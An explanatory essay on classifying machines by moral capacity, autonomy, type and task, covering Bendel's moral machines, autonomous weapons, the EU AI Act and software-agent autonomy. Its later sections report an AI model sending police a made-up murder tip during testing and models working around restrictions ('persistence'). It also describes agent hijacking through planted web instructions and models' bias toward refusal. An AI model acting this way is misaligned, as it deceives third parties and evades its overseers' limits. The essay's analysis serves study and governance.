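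Models do well when asked for a justification, which is Moor's preferred test. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that the advice was persuasive, but its prose may have persuaded people as well as its reasoning.

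Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself in MoReBench, also from 2025. The test has 1,000 moral scenarios, and experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about each one should include or avoid. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they reasoned about the scenarios. This is good evidence for treating moral capacity as a separate scale, since a model can improve at most of what its makers measure without improving at moral reasoning.

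Another 2025 study found a more basic weakness when Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, and to samples of Americans. The models' answers favoured doing nothing more strongly than people's did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people didn't. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when they ask whether to keep quiet. Comparisons between versions of a model suggested that the biases came from the training that turns it into a chatbot. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

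The "no" bias affects whether a language model counts as an explicit agent under Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' test. Language models easily meet the second condition, because nobody can guarantee what they will do. To meet the first, their behaviour has to fit some theory of ethical action better than it fits any other. If "it usually says no" predicts a model's answers best, the model isn't an explicit agent in that situation, however thoughtful its explanations sound. A model could therefore be an explicit agent on some subjects and not on others. There is no similar case for calling any model a full ethical agent, because nobody has shown that language models have consciousness or free will.

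It is also unclear what standard to hold models to. People judge humans, AI systems and the designers of those systems differently, so *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) challenges the common assumption that an AI system should do what a human would do in its place. Moor's wording avoids this assumption, since he would ask people what a robot should do.

The same model can have different positions on Wallach and Allen's axes, depending on how it is used. In a chat window it resembles MedEthEx, with considerable sensitivity and little autonomy. If a company lets it send emails and delete files, its autonomy rises but its sensitivity does not. It may even become less sensitive in practice. The researchers in these studies explicitly presented each case as a dilemma, whereas a model clearing out a shared folder has to notice for itself that the folder contains someone's only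 copy of a document.

### Adding complexity and predictability

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, thinks Moor's kinds are still useful but no longer enough for regulators, and proposes also rating systems on complexity, autonomy and predictability. Complexity corresponds to the duties on risk management in the European Union's AI Act, autonomy to those on human oversight, and predictability to those requiring that people be able to interpret and trace what a system does.

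The factors distinguish machines that Moor's kinds group together. A cash machine and a program that learns to filter harmful posts could both be implicit agents, but the filter is far more complex and harder to predict, so it needs closer checking. Czyszczoń classifies most current AI as implicit, arguing that its moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description fits a cash machine better than a language model, which gets much of its moral behaviour from training.

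The proposal is purely conceptual. Czyszczoń acknowledges that its thresholds for autonomy and unpredictability still need empirical work, so a regulator couldn't yet use it to decide which systems require an audit. The factors also overlap, because complexity matters largely by making a system harder to predict. None of them measures moral capacity. A simple, predictable program that advises doctors on ethics could get the same three ratings as one that calculates their pay, and only Moor's kinds would distinguish them.

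## How type and task change the moral questions

If a program miscalculates a doctor's pay, the doctor is short of money until someone corrects it. If a program that advises doctors on ethics gives bad advice about a patient's refusal, the result could be an operation that nobody can undo. The two programs raise different moral questions because they have different tasks. The general argument goes like this:

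1. Which moral questions a machine raises depends on whom it can affect, how it can affect them, and what chance anyone has to correct a mistake.
2. A machine's type and task determine much of this.
3. So a machine's type and task determine much of which moral questions it raises.

The conclusion is about moral questions, and people who agree on the questions can still disagree about the answers. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Type limits how a machine can affect people. A program without a body can't run into them, but it can give them bad directions. Task determines who is nearby. Bendel remarks that self-sufficient machines on scientific missions in volcano craters or on Mars rarely face moral conflicts. A delivery robot might have wheels and cameras similar to a Mars rover's, but it shares the pavement with people, including children.

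### Five features that matter

- Physical or verbal effect: a machine can act on bodies and objects, or on what people believe. Service robots often do both, as Bendel (2017) points out in *LADYBIRD*. For example, a care robot might hand someone a pill or tell them that they have already taken it. Verbal harm usually depends on somebody believing the machine, which gives them a chance to reject what it says, but it can spread widely. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, note that political misinformation may do little to society if a few people see it and much more if it spreads through social media. Some effects fit neither heading. An order to sell shares changes who owns what.
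- Exposure and consent: a passenger chose to get into the driverless car, but the cyclist beside it had no say.
- Time to intervene: this is the time between the machine's choice and its effect. An email program that holds each message for ten minutes gives its user time to stop one. An emergency brake gives nobody any time.
- Reversibility: a company can refund a wrong charge, provided somebody notices it. Nobody can reverse a death.
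- Aim or side effect: to tell which of these a harm is, imagine that the machine works perfectly. A perfect car would hurt almost nobody, while a perfect anti-personnel weapon would still kill people. Surgical robots cut people open on purpose, but to benefit a patient who has usually agreed to it, so the features have to be considered together.

The table applies these features to five machines. The entries are rough, and a different setting would change some of them.

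| Machine and task | Main effect | Exposed without having agreed | Time to intervene | Can people undo the harm? | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, cleaning a flat | Physical | Insects, pets, guests | Seconds, if someone is home | Usually, except for the insects | Side effect |
| Chatbot, answering customers | Verbal | Few people besides the user | Until the user acts on the answer | Often | Side effect |
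| Trading program, buying and selling shares | Financial | Other investors, savers | Often almost none | Partly, with money | Side effect |
| Self-driving car, carrying passengers | Physical | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | Often less than a second | Not if someone dies | Side effect |
| Armed drone, attacking people | Physical | Everyone in the area | Seconds or minutes | No | Aim |

Even though these features matter so much, classifying machines by type and task is still useful, because people can usually tell a machine's type and task before it has done anything, while the features are harder to see. A town council that receives an application to test delivery robots knows at once to ask about pavements and blind pedestrians. Type and task help people predict the features, but mislead them whenever the prediction is wrong.

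### Simple and complex moral machines

Bendel calls a machine that people have designed to make morally good decisions a "moral machine". A simple moral machine follows a few rules in the standard situations it was built for, or decides by observing and comparing stored cases. A complex one must cope with many morally charged situations. His examples of complex machines are self-driving cars in accidents involving people and military drones programmed to kill particular targets. He adds that humans also tend to fail in such situations, and that critics of the machines often forget this.

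Whether a machine counts as simple or complex depends more on its task than on its type. A car that has to weigh one person's life against another's is complex, but the same car is simple if its designers only give it the task of braking for animals. Bendel offers the two terms as a guide and doesn't want a sharp line between them.

A simple moral rule can still be hard to carry out. One of Bendel's simple machines is a wind turbine that shuts down to protect birds. *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (Bendel, 2022) describes a real system of this kind, Spain's DTBird, which detects birds with optical sensors, sounds a warning and can stop the rotors. The detection works well, but large rotors take time to stop, so a bird that is already close may still die.

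### Decision trees and the braking car

Bendel's method for designing simple moral machines is the annotated decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions the machine can carry out. The designer writes the type of machine and its moral goal at the edge of the chart, puts one task in the starting box, and only then writes the questions. A machine with several tasks needs several trees. The annotations give the reasons for each question. They must include moral reasons, and the designer can add others, such as cost or operational safety.

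One of the trees is for a car that brakes for humans and animals. The task is driving, and the questions go roughly like this:

1. Is there anything in the lane less than 40 metres ahead? If not, the car drives on.
2. Is it a human? If so, the car makes an emergency stop.
3. Is it an animal? If so, the response depends on the species. The car should avoid hitting larger animals and take special care with rare ones. It ignores insects and molluscs, since a car that braked for every insect would hardly move in summer.
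4. If it isn't a living thing, is it large? If so, the car brakes to protect itself and its passengers.

Small objects such as nails can also cause serious damage, but Bendel leaves some cases out to keep the tree manageable. The car never compares one person with another, so this tree avoids the well-known crash dilemmas.

Bendel says that a formula should replace the 40 metres, because that distance may be too short at high speed and too long at low speed. The standard formula for stopping distance shows why:

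d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold, and a is how quickly the car slows down. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose t is 0.5 seconds and a is 7 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a dry road. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. At 100 km/h it travels 13.9 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, or 69 metres in all, because doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

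With these values, 40 metres is enough to stop from speeds up to about 73 km/h. A car doing 100 km/h that reacted only at 40 metres would still be going at over 70 km/h when it reached the person. A car doing 50 km/h would start an emergency stop almost twice as far away as it needed to, perhaps for someone who would have crossed in time, and the car behind might hit it. If a wet road reduces a to 4, the car needs about 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

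The designer can tell from the word "car" in the chart's header that stopping distance needs attention, which nobody designing a chatbot has to consider. What the distance should be depends on the speed and the road, so the designer can't work it out from the header alone.

The formula also can't determine whom the car should brake for. Braking hard for a hedgehog endangers the people in the car behind, who never agreed to take that risk. In some countries the law may forbid braking for small animals. Bendel suggests that the system could work only when there is hardly any traffic, or that the car could pass over the animal between its wheels. The car remains a concept. Bendel presented it to Daimler and Audi and got the impression that carmakers regard dead small animals as collateral damage.

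The method also has problems. Bendel asks what happens if the sensors are uncertain, if people deliberately fool them, or if the part of the program that runs the car conflicts with the part that makes moral decisions. He also notes that many people would rather run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. A tree based on size and rarity might not reflect that preference, and it isn't obvious that it should. Designers have to write down their reasons to build the tree, so other people can at least see which preferences they have built in.

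### LADYBIRD

LADYBIRD is Bendel's design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Its decision tree resembles the car's. The robot checks whether there is something in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The robot stops for a ladybird but doesn't need to stop for a cat, which is too big for the nozzle.

Three students built a prototype in 2017. It had only a colour sensor. When it recognised a simplified ladybird, it stopped in front of it and sounded a warning, for which the students had chosen a woman's scream. Colour alone is poor evidence of a ladybird, since a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Bendel had recommended combining colour with pattern and image recognition.

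The vacuum cleaner raises much easier moral questions than the car, although both have to respond to an animal in their path. At 0.3 metres per second, with the same reaction time and deceleration as the car, it needs about 16 centimetres to stop. No one is driving behind it, so a sudden stop won't cause a rear-end collision, and if it stops because it mistakes a crumb for an animal, the floor stays dirty for a while.

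Bendel concludes more broadly from this that the owner's morality is often enough for moral machines in the home and garden. He is responding to critics, who often claim that such machines would need a global ethics that everyone accepts and are bound to fail because there isn't one. Someone who wants to spare insects can buy a vacuum cleaner that does so, just as people buy fair trade coffee, and someone who hates spiders can have it modified to suck them up.

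This answers the critics, because a manufacturer can sell LADYBIRD without persuading everyone that insects matter, but it is weaker as a moral argument. If it is wrong to kill ladybirds for convenience, it is also wrong for owners who don't mind doing it. Letting owners choose seems acceptable for ladybirds mainly because people reasonably disagree about whether insects can suffer. Few people would accept a robot mower that could be set to ignore hedgehogs, which robot mowers do injure and kill. Bendel's students later built a mower that stops for hedgehogs, using a thermal camera and a program trained on more than 300 pictures of the animals.

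Changing the task changes the moral questions even if the machine stays the same. Some robot vacuum cleaners let their owners view the camera feed on a phone while away from home. A machine used this way monitors people as well as cleaning, including guests and flatmates who may not know about it. The main question is then about privacy, which the ladybird tree does not address.

### Does an objection to weapons also apply to cars?

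Philosophers have tested how much type and task matter by comparing autonomous weapons with driverless cars. Eggert's *Autonomised harming* treats both as ways of delegating decisions about whether and whom to harm. Yet people usually ask different questions about each. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks how cars should behave and how to distribute responsibility and risk. For weapons, it asks whether they would make wars worse, and whether an army that can kill without risk to itself has fewer reasons not to kill.

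Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that would explain this difference. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they complained that many existing objections to autonomous weapons relied on faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition, and that many would apply equally to driverless cars, which most people welcome.

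Their own objection is that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and machines can't. They illustrate it with a sociopathic soldier in a just war who follows orders, obeys the rules of war and kills only enemy soldiers, but never sees anyone's suffering as a reason to hold back. They argue that if sending him into battle is troubling, sending an autonomous weapon should be just as troubling, even if it chooses its targets as well as a good soldier would.

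A car that must choose which of two people to hit also makes a life-and-death decision without acting for moral reasons, so the objection seems to apply to cars too. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports a two-part reply from Purves and colleagues. First, cars exist to carry people safely, so lethal choices aren't part of their everyday operation. Second, such choices will be rare for cars but routine for weapons. Purves and colleagues accept that this reply might fail. If it does, they would demand a very high standard of any machine that makes morally serious decisions, and they suspect no machine could meet it.

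Dombrovszki finds neither part of the reply convincing. On frequency, he argues that only accidental killings of civilians should count, because enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, and this makes the difference between weapons and cars much smaller. But the sociopathic soldier is supposed to be troubling even though he kills only legitimate targets, so anyone who shares that reaction will count every killing. Dombrovszki's stronger objection is that Purves and colleagues don't say how many lethal decisions would be too many. If it is wrong for a machine to make such a decision at all, making fewer of them reduces the total wrong but doesn't make any one of them acceptable.

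Dombrovszki answers the point about purpose by saying that an army in a just war uses weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace. That is why the army fights, but the weapon still achieves this by killing people, while a car can reach the station without hurting anyone. This seems to be a real moral difference between the two machines, although it doesn't by itself show that the weapon is wrong. It also doesn't apply to every weapon, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could work perfectly without killing anyone.

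Dombrovszki also challenges the objection itself, arguing that because soldiers act within a chain of command, it may be enough if the commander has the right intention. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers sometimes act for the wrong reasons, and concludes that a weapon that can't do so is preferable to them. A soldier may shoot out of revenge, which a machine can't do. The same argument would favour a driverless car over a driver in a rage. Both replies weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but they don't remove the difference in purpose.

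Several other objections apply to both weapons and cars. Dombrovszki observes that criminals could hack either machine, and either could malfunction or leave a gap in responsibility, yet ethicists tend to treat these as problems to solve for cars and as reasons to ban weapons. He is right that this is inconsistent when the argument is the same. He also suggests that a faulty weapon would mostly endanger combatants because it would operate only in militarised zones. This is less convincing, since armies often fight in cities where civilians still live.

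So type and task don't change every moral question. Both machines raise the question of who is responsible for a mistake, but the question of whether anyone should build the machine even if it never makes a mistake applies mainly to weapons.

### Machines that fit several categories

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone and, after a series of robberies, fits each drone with a gun that can fire at thieves. Each drone is still a UAV, and nearly all its flights are ordinary deliveries. It might fire once in ten years, perhaps less often than a driverless car faces a lethal choice. But harming people is now one of its purposes, and the company has to justify that to everyone under its flight path. Purpose matters much more here than frequency, and the labels "UAV" and "delivery" don't reveal the problem.

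A buyer can give software a new task without its makers knowing. Dombrovszki imagines an army that buys software for driverless cars and uses it to automate infantry fighting vehicles. The program may still steer around obstacles, as it did in cars. He thinks it would be unfair to blame its programmers, who had considered cyclists but not soldiers, for what the vehicle does in battle.

A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify because its makers haven't given it a single task. One model might chat with a retired woman, manage her savings and control a robot that tidies her house. One approach is to treat it as three machines and ask the usual questions about each. This works for many problems, because whether the robot might knock her over, for example, has little to do with how the model manages her savings.

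Other problems arise only when one model combines tasks. Suppose a woman uses the same model for conversation and for trading shares, and she tells it, "I can't stand worrying about those shares any more." A friend would take this as a complaint, but a stockbroker might take it as an instruction to sell. The model has to decide which she meant, and a mistake could cost her much of her pension. Bendel's rule of one decision tree for each task isn't enough here, because the trees for chatting and trading might both omit that question. The designer also has to consider how one task can trigger another. A simple solution in this case is for the model to ask her before selling anything.

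These cases weaken premise 2. It holds if "task" includes everything people have equipped a machine to do in a particular setting, but not if "task" means only the machine's advertised purpose.

### The EU's classification by purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI by what it is for. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but the level doesn't determine which legal duties apply. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while a program that plays chess unsupervised is not.

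The Act bans some practices and attaches strict duties to high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. The second criterion depends partly on the type of machine. Cars and civil drones have their own safety laws, and most of the Act's high-risk duties apply to them only through those laws.

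Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, and its instructions, advertising and technical documents determine the intended purpose. A company could try to avoid the duties by describing its product narrowly, but its salespeople would have to describe it the same way. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to try.

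The Act doesn't apply to systems in so far as they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover an army's armed drones, although few machines raise more serious moral questions. The exemption exists because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so it isn't evidence that lawmakers thought such drones harmless. A legal classification has to reflect who has the power to make the rules as well as what is at stake.

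General-purpose models have separate rules because they have no single intended purpose. Their providers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is based on the scale of training rather than the model's task, which suggests that lawmakers didn't think purpose was enough to classify these models.

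Someone who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. Suppose a furniture shop licenses a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then uses it to rank job applicants. The new use makes the chatbot a high-risk system, so the law treats the shop as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original company must still help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. It seems fair to hold whoever chose the new task responsible, but a small shop may not know how to test a language model for bias, even if it has a duty to do so.

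The 2026 amendments kept this structure. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the changes as mainly concerning deadlines, the powers of supervisory authorities and legal clarity. The definition of intended purpose is unchanged. The definition of a safety component now refers to purpose more explicitly, by stating that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

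The amendments also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The duties for systems on the list of uses, including the shop's recruitment tool, now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

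## Software agents

The user of a software agent may change its purpose several times a day, asking it to plan a trip in the morning and dispute a phone bill in the afternoon. The agent's maker can't foresee all these uses, so the moral questions depend heavily on what users ask for and how much they leave to the agent.

### From sorting mail to running errands

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, described some of the best-known early agents in 1994 and compared them to personal assistants. One handled email and recorded what its user did with each message. When a new message arrived, the agent searched its memory for similar ones, predicted what the user would do and calculated a confidence level for the prediction. The user set two thresholds. The agent acted by itself if the confidence level was above the higher threshold, and suggested an action and waited for approval if it was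 between the two. By adjusting the thresholds, users could let the agent act often by itself or make it seek approval nearly every time.

In 1997 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser sought to distinguish agents from other programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares this definition with six others. A payroll program that reads the hours people worked and prints their payslips doesn't qualify, because the payslips don't normally change what it reads next and it stops after one run. The definition is still easy to meet, since Franklin and Graesser accepted a thermostat as a very simple agent.

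Software agents still have no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI calls agents systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that always runs the same ten steps, and uses a model only to write the covering email, might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's seems more useful for ethics because it picks out programs whose next step nobody has fixed in advance.

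### The agent cycle

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program, which they call a scaffold, and give it tools such as a web browser. Take a teacher in Zurich who needs to get to a conference in Lisbon for under €600. The agent works in a cycle:

1. Goal: the scaffold gives the model the teacher's request, the developer's instructions and a list of the tools.
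2. Plan: the model writes out some steps, such as finding flights, comparing hotels and booking.
3. Tool use: the model writes a command in a set format, for example to search for flights on 12 May, and the scaffold carries it out.
4. Observation: the scaffold adds the search results to the text the model works from.
5. Next step: the model processes everything so far and either issues another command, changes the plan, asks the teacher something or stops.

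The last three steps repeat until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. A chatbot might also tell the teacher which flight is cheapest, but she would have to buy the ticket herself, while the agent can buy it for her. The same model can serve as either a chatbot or an agent, depending on whether a program executes what the model writes.

Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step task correctly. Real agents do better when they can see that something went wrong. For example, an agent can cancel and try again if the confirmation page shows the wrong date. But it won't see an error on any page if it has wrongly assumed that the teacher doesn't mind arriving at three in the morning.

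### Five roles for the user

Under the five levels that Feng and colleagues base on the user's role, the teacher's trip would go roughly like this:

1. Operator: the teacher runs the searches and makes every choice. The agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a hotel's reviews. It may suggest a next step but doesn't take it.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan and the teacher edits it. The agent compares flights while she looks for a hotel near a friend's flat, and she can take over its work at any point.
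3. Consultant: the agent does the planning and booking, and asks about her preferences along the way. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent chooses the flight and hotel. It comes back to her only if it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as paying.
5. Observer: the agent books everything. She can read its log and switch it off, but she can't redirect it.

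When the user's role changes from consultant to approver, the agent asks her different questions. A level 3 agent asks what she needs from a hotel, which prompts her to mention that she uses a wheelchair. If a level 4 agent instead asks whether it should book a particular hotel, she has to notice for herself that the hotel has no lift.

Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, or where human involvement would only make the result worse. Neither condition holds for the trip, because the agent is spending real money and the teacher has information the agent lacks about what she wants. Using an off-switch would not refund a ticket the agent had already bought.

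They also propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one setting, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increase user involvement until its success rate reached a chosen threshold.

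Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed, but this test measures how much help the agent needs, so the two don't quite match. An incompetent agent that never consults anybody would fail every round and get no level, although its users would need a warning more than most.

### Four dimensions instead of one

We also can't tell from the teacher's role what the agent could do to her bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe agents on four dimensions. The first is autonomy, which they rate on a six-step scale adapted from the car industry's. The others are efficacy (how far an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle).

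An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change and where it operates. The three environments are simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) and physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. An agent with limited impact in a simulation scores 1, and each step up in impact or environment adds 1. The maximum is 5, for comprehensive control of a physical environment. A robot with limited impact in a real room scores 3, as does an agent with intermediate impact that works through people.

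The booking agent is hard to classify by environment. It handles no physical objects, so its environment isn't physical in the ordinary sense, but it isn't mediated either, because the agent can spend €600 without any person acting on its advice. Many of today's agents fall between these two categories because they work with payments, emails and online forms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility may need to be added. Reversibility would help here because it would distinguish a refundable room from a non-refundable flight.

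Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals an agent has to balance and constraints it has to respect. "Get me to Lisbon" is simpler than "get me to Lisbon for under €600 without missing Thursday's class". Agents at the top of the scale can create their own goals without limit and interpret vague ones. These two abilities seem quite different, since any assistant asked to "book me something nice" has to interpret a vague goal, but few assistants create new goals of their own.

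### How much independence people grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports measurements of agent autonomy, mostly from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

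The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users were still paying attention but had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is reasonable for programmers, who can test the result and undo most changes. We can infer less about people who use agents to send emails or spend money, since they may not discover a mistake until a stranger replies.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published the same month, covers 30 agents and uses Feng and colleagues' levels. Agents that operate a web browser were mostly at levels 4 and 5, with few ways for a user to step in while they worked. The developers of 25 of the agents had published no results from their own safety tests.

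### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents by how much of a program the language model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether and how to continue. At the highest level, which they want developers to stop short of, the model writes and runs new code.

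Mitchell and colleagues considered how an agent's benefits and risks change as it gains control, using 14 values such as privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can save its user more time. Many risks grow too, and safety worries them most, since steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. Below the top level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and might do things its developers never foresaw, including overriding the limits they set. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in going that far, and conclude that people should always keep some control.

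Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports checks by people with independent evidence, but not every kind of human check. When the teacher approves a hotel, for instance, she may have seen only what the agent showed her.

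It's unclear which agents the proposal covers. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. Coding agents now do this routinely, often inside a restricted folder or a sealed-off computer. The proposal would rule out some of the most useful agents if it follows the scale but allow them if it follows the definition, in which case the important question is how good the constraints are.

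Whether an agent writes code is also a poor guide to how closely people supervise it. An agent that asks its user to approve every program before running it would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but only at level 4 of Feng and colleagues'. An agent that fills in web forms with a fixed set of tools would be one step lower on the first scale but at level 5 of the second if it runs unsupervised, and it could easily do more harm than the agent that writes code.

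Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think full autonomy is undesirable, unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should stay under some human control. This seems right in principle, but human control slows the work when a person needs a day to check what an agent does in a minute. Their argument is more convincing as a reason to limit what agents can access than as a reason to stop them writing code.

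### What did the user authorise?

People have long acted through brokers, solicitors and estate agents, and the law has rules for what these agents may do on someone's behalf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider its principles on loyalty, disclosure and the scope of authority relevant to AI. A human travel agent with a budget of €600 can pay an ordinary booking fee, because the job requires it, but can't sign the customer up for a credit card to get a discount. A human agent understands this without being told, whereas a software agent might treat anything not forbidden as permitted.

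An agent also has to take its instructions from the right person. Mitchell and colleagues describe "hijacking", in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to hand over confidential information. If a traveller found an order on a hotel's website to email her passport number, she would ignore it. An agent likewise has to distinguish information it has found from instructions given by its user, although both reach the model as text.

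User approval is meant to keep an agent within its authority, which requires users to read what they approve. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", and that agents might exploit it to gain more independence than their users intended. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

Asking more often probably makes this worse. If the agent asks the teacher 40 times whether it may open a page, she may well click "yes" to the non-refundable fare without noticing. A single question just before payment, with the price, dates and refund terms, would protect her better. The agent would then have to recognise which actions have serious consequences, and that takes some of the ethical sensitivity that Wallach and Allen treat as separate from autonomy.

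Chains of agents add another difficulty. The teacher's agent might pass the hotel search to a second agent, which passes the booking to a third. She asked for a quiet, step-free room near the conference, but by the time the request reaches the third agent it may have become "cheap room near conference centre". Under agency law, broadly, agents can't pass on more authority than they have, and they often need permission to delegate at all. A similar rule for software would require each agent to pass on the limits along with the task. Without it, the teacher could get a room she can't enter even if every agent followed its instructions, and it would be hard to find anyone to blame.

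Strangers have even less protection, because the five levels describe only what the user does. If the agent reserves six refundable rooms while the teacher decides, other travellers may find the hotel full, and her approval doesn't make that fair to them.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit tips.

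The message began "I may have information regarding this case", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It said the sender recalled someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes, and the model left the name and contact fields blank.

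The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive". They didn't rule out submitting forms, so the model had to determine whether a made-up murder tip counted as destructive. A temporary worker with the same instructions would probably have realised that they shouldn't practise on this form.

Based on the record, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view could change. The blank contact fields fit that explanation. But someone reading the tip couldn't have known whether it was meant to deceive, and a detective who followed it up would have wasted the same amount of time either way.

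Anthropic described most of the incidents it disclosed that day as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't complete its task. The tip looks like a different kind of failure, because no restriction was blocking the model. It had plenty of independence but didn't respond to the fact that the page involved real investigators and a grieving family. Stricter instructions would help but wouldn't be enough. In a separate incident, Fortune reports, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

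The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases it describes had "minimal real-world impact". The police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to pose as a witness. These statements are compatible because the police were talking about what could have happened. Police told Fox 29 that a person reviews every tip (*Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*). That protects investigations from a single false tip, but a large number of false tips could bury one from a real witness.

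Anthropic was responsible, because it let a model act on random live websites without a person checking each submission. The police had not agreed to take part in the test. Nobody could have predicted this particular tip, but a random selection of web pages will eventually include some where an invented message matters, such as those of police forces and hospitals.

The human role was at most that of an observer, in Feng and colleagues' terms, and nobody seems to have noticed the tip until Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since stopped that testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

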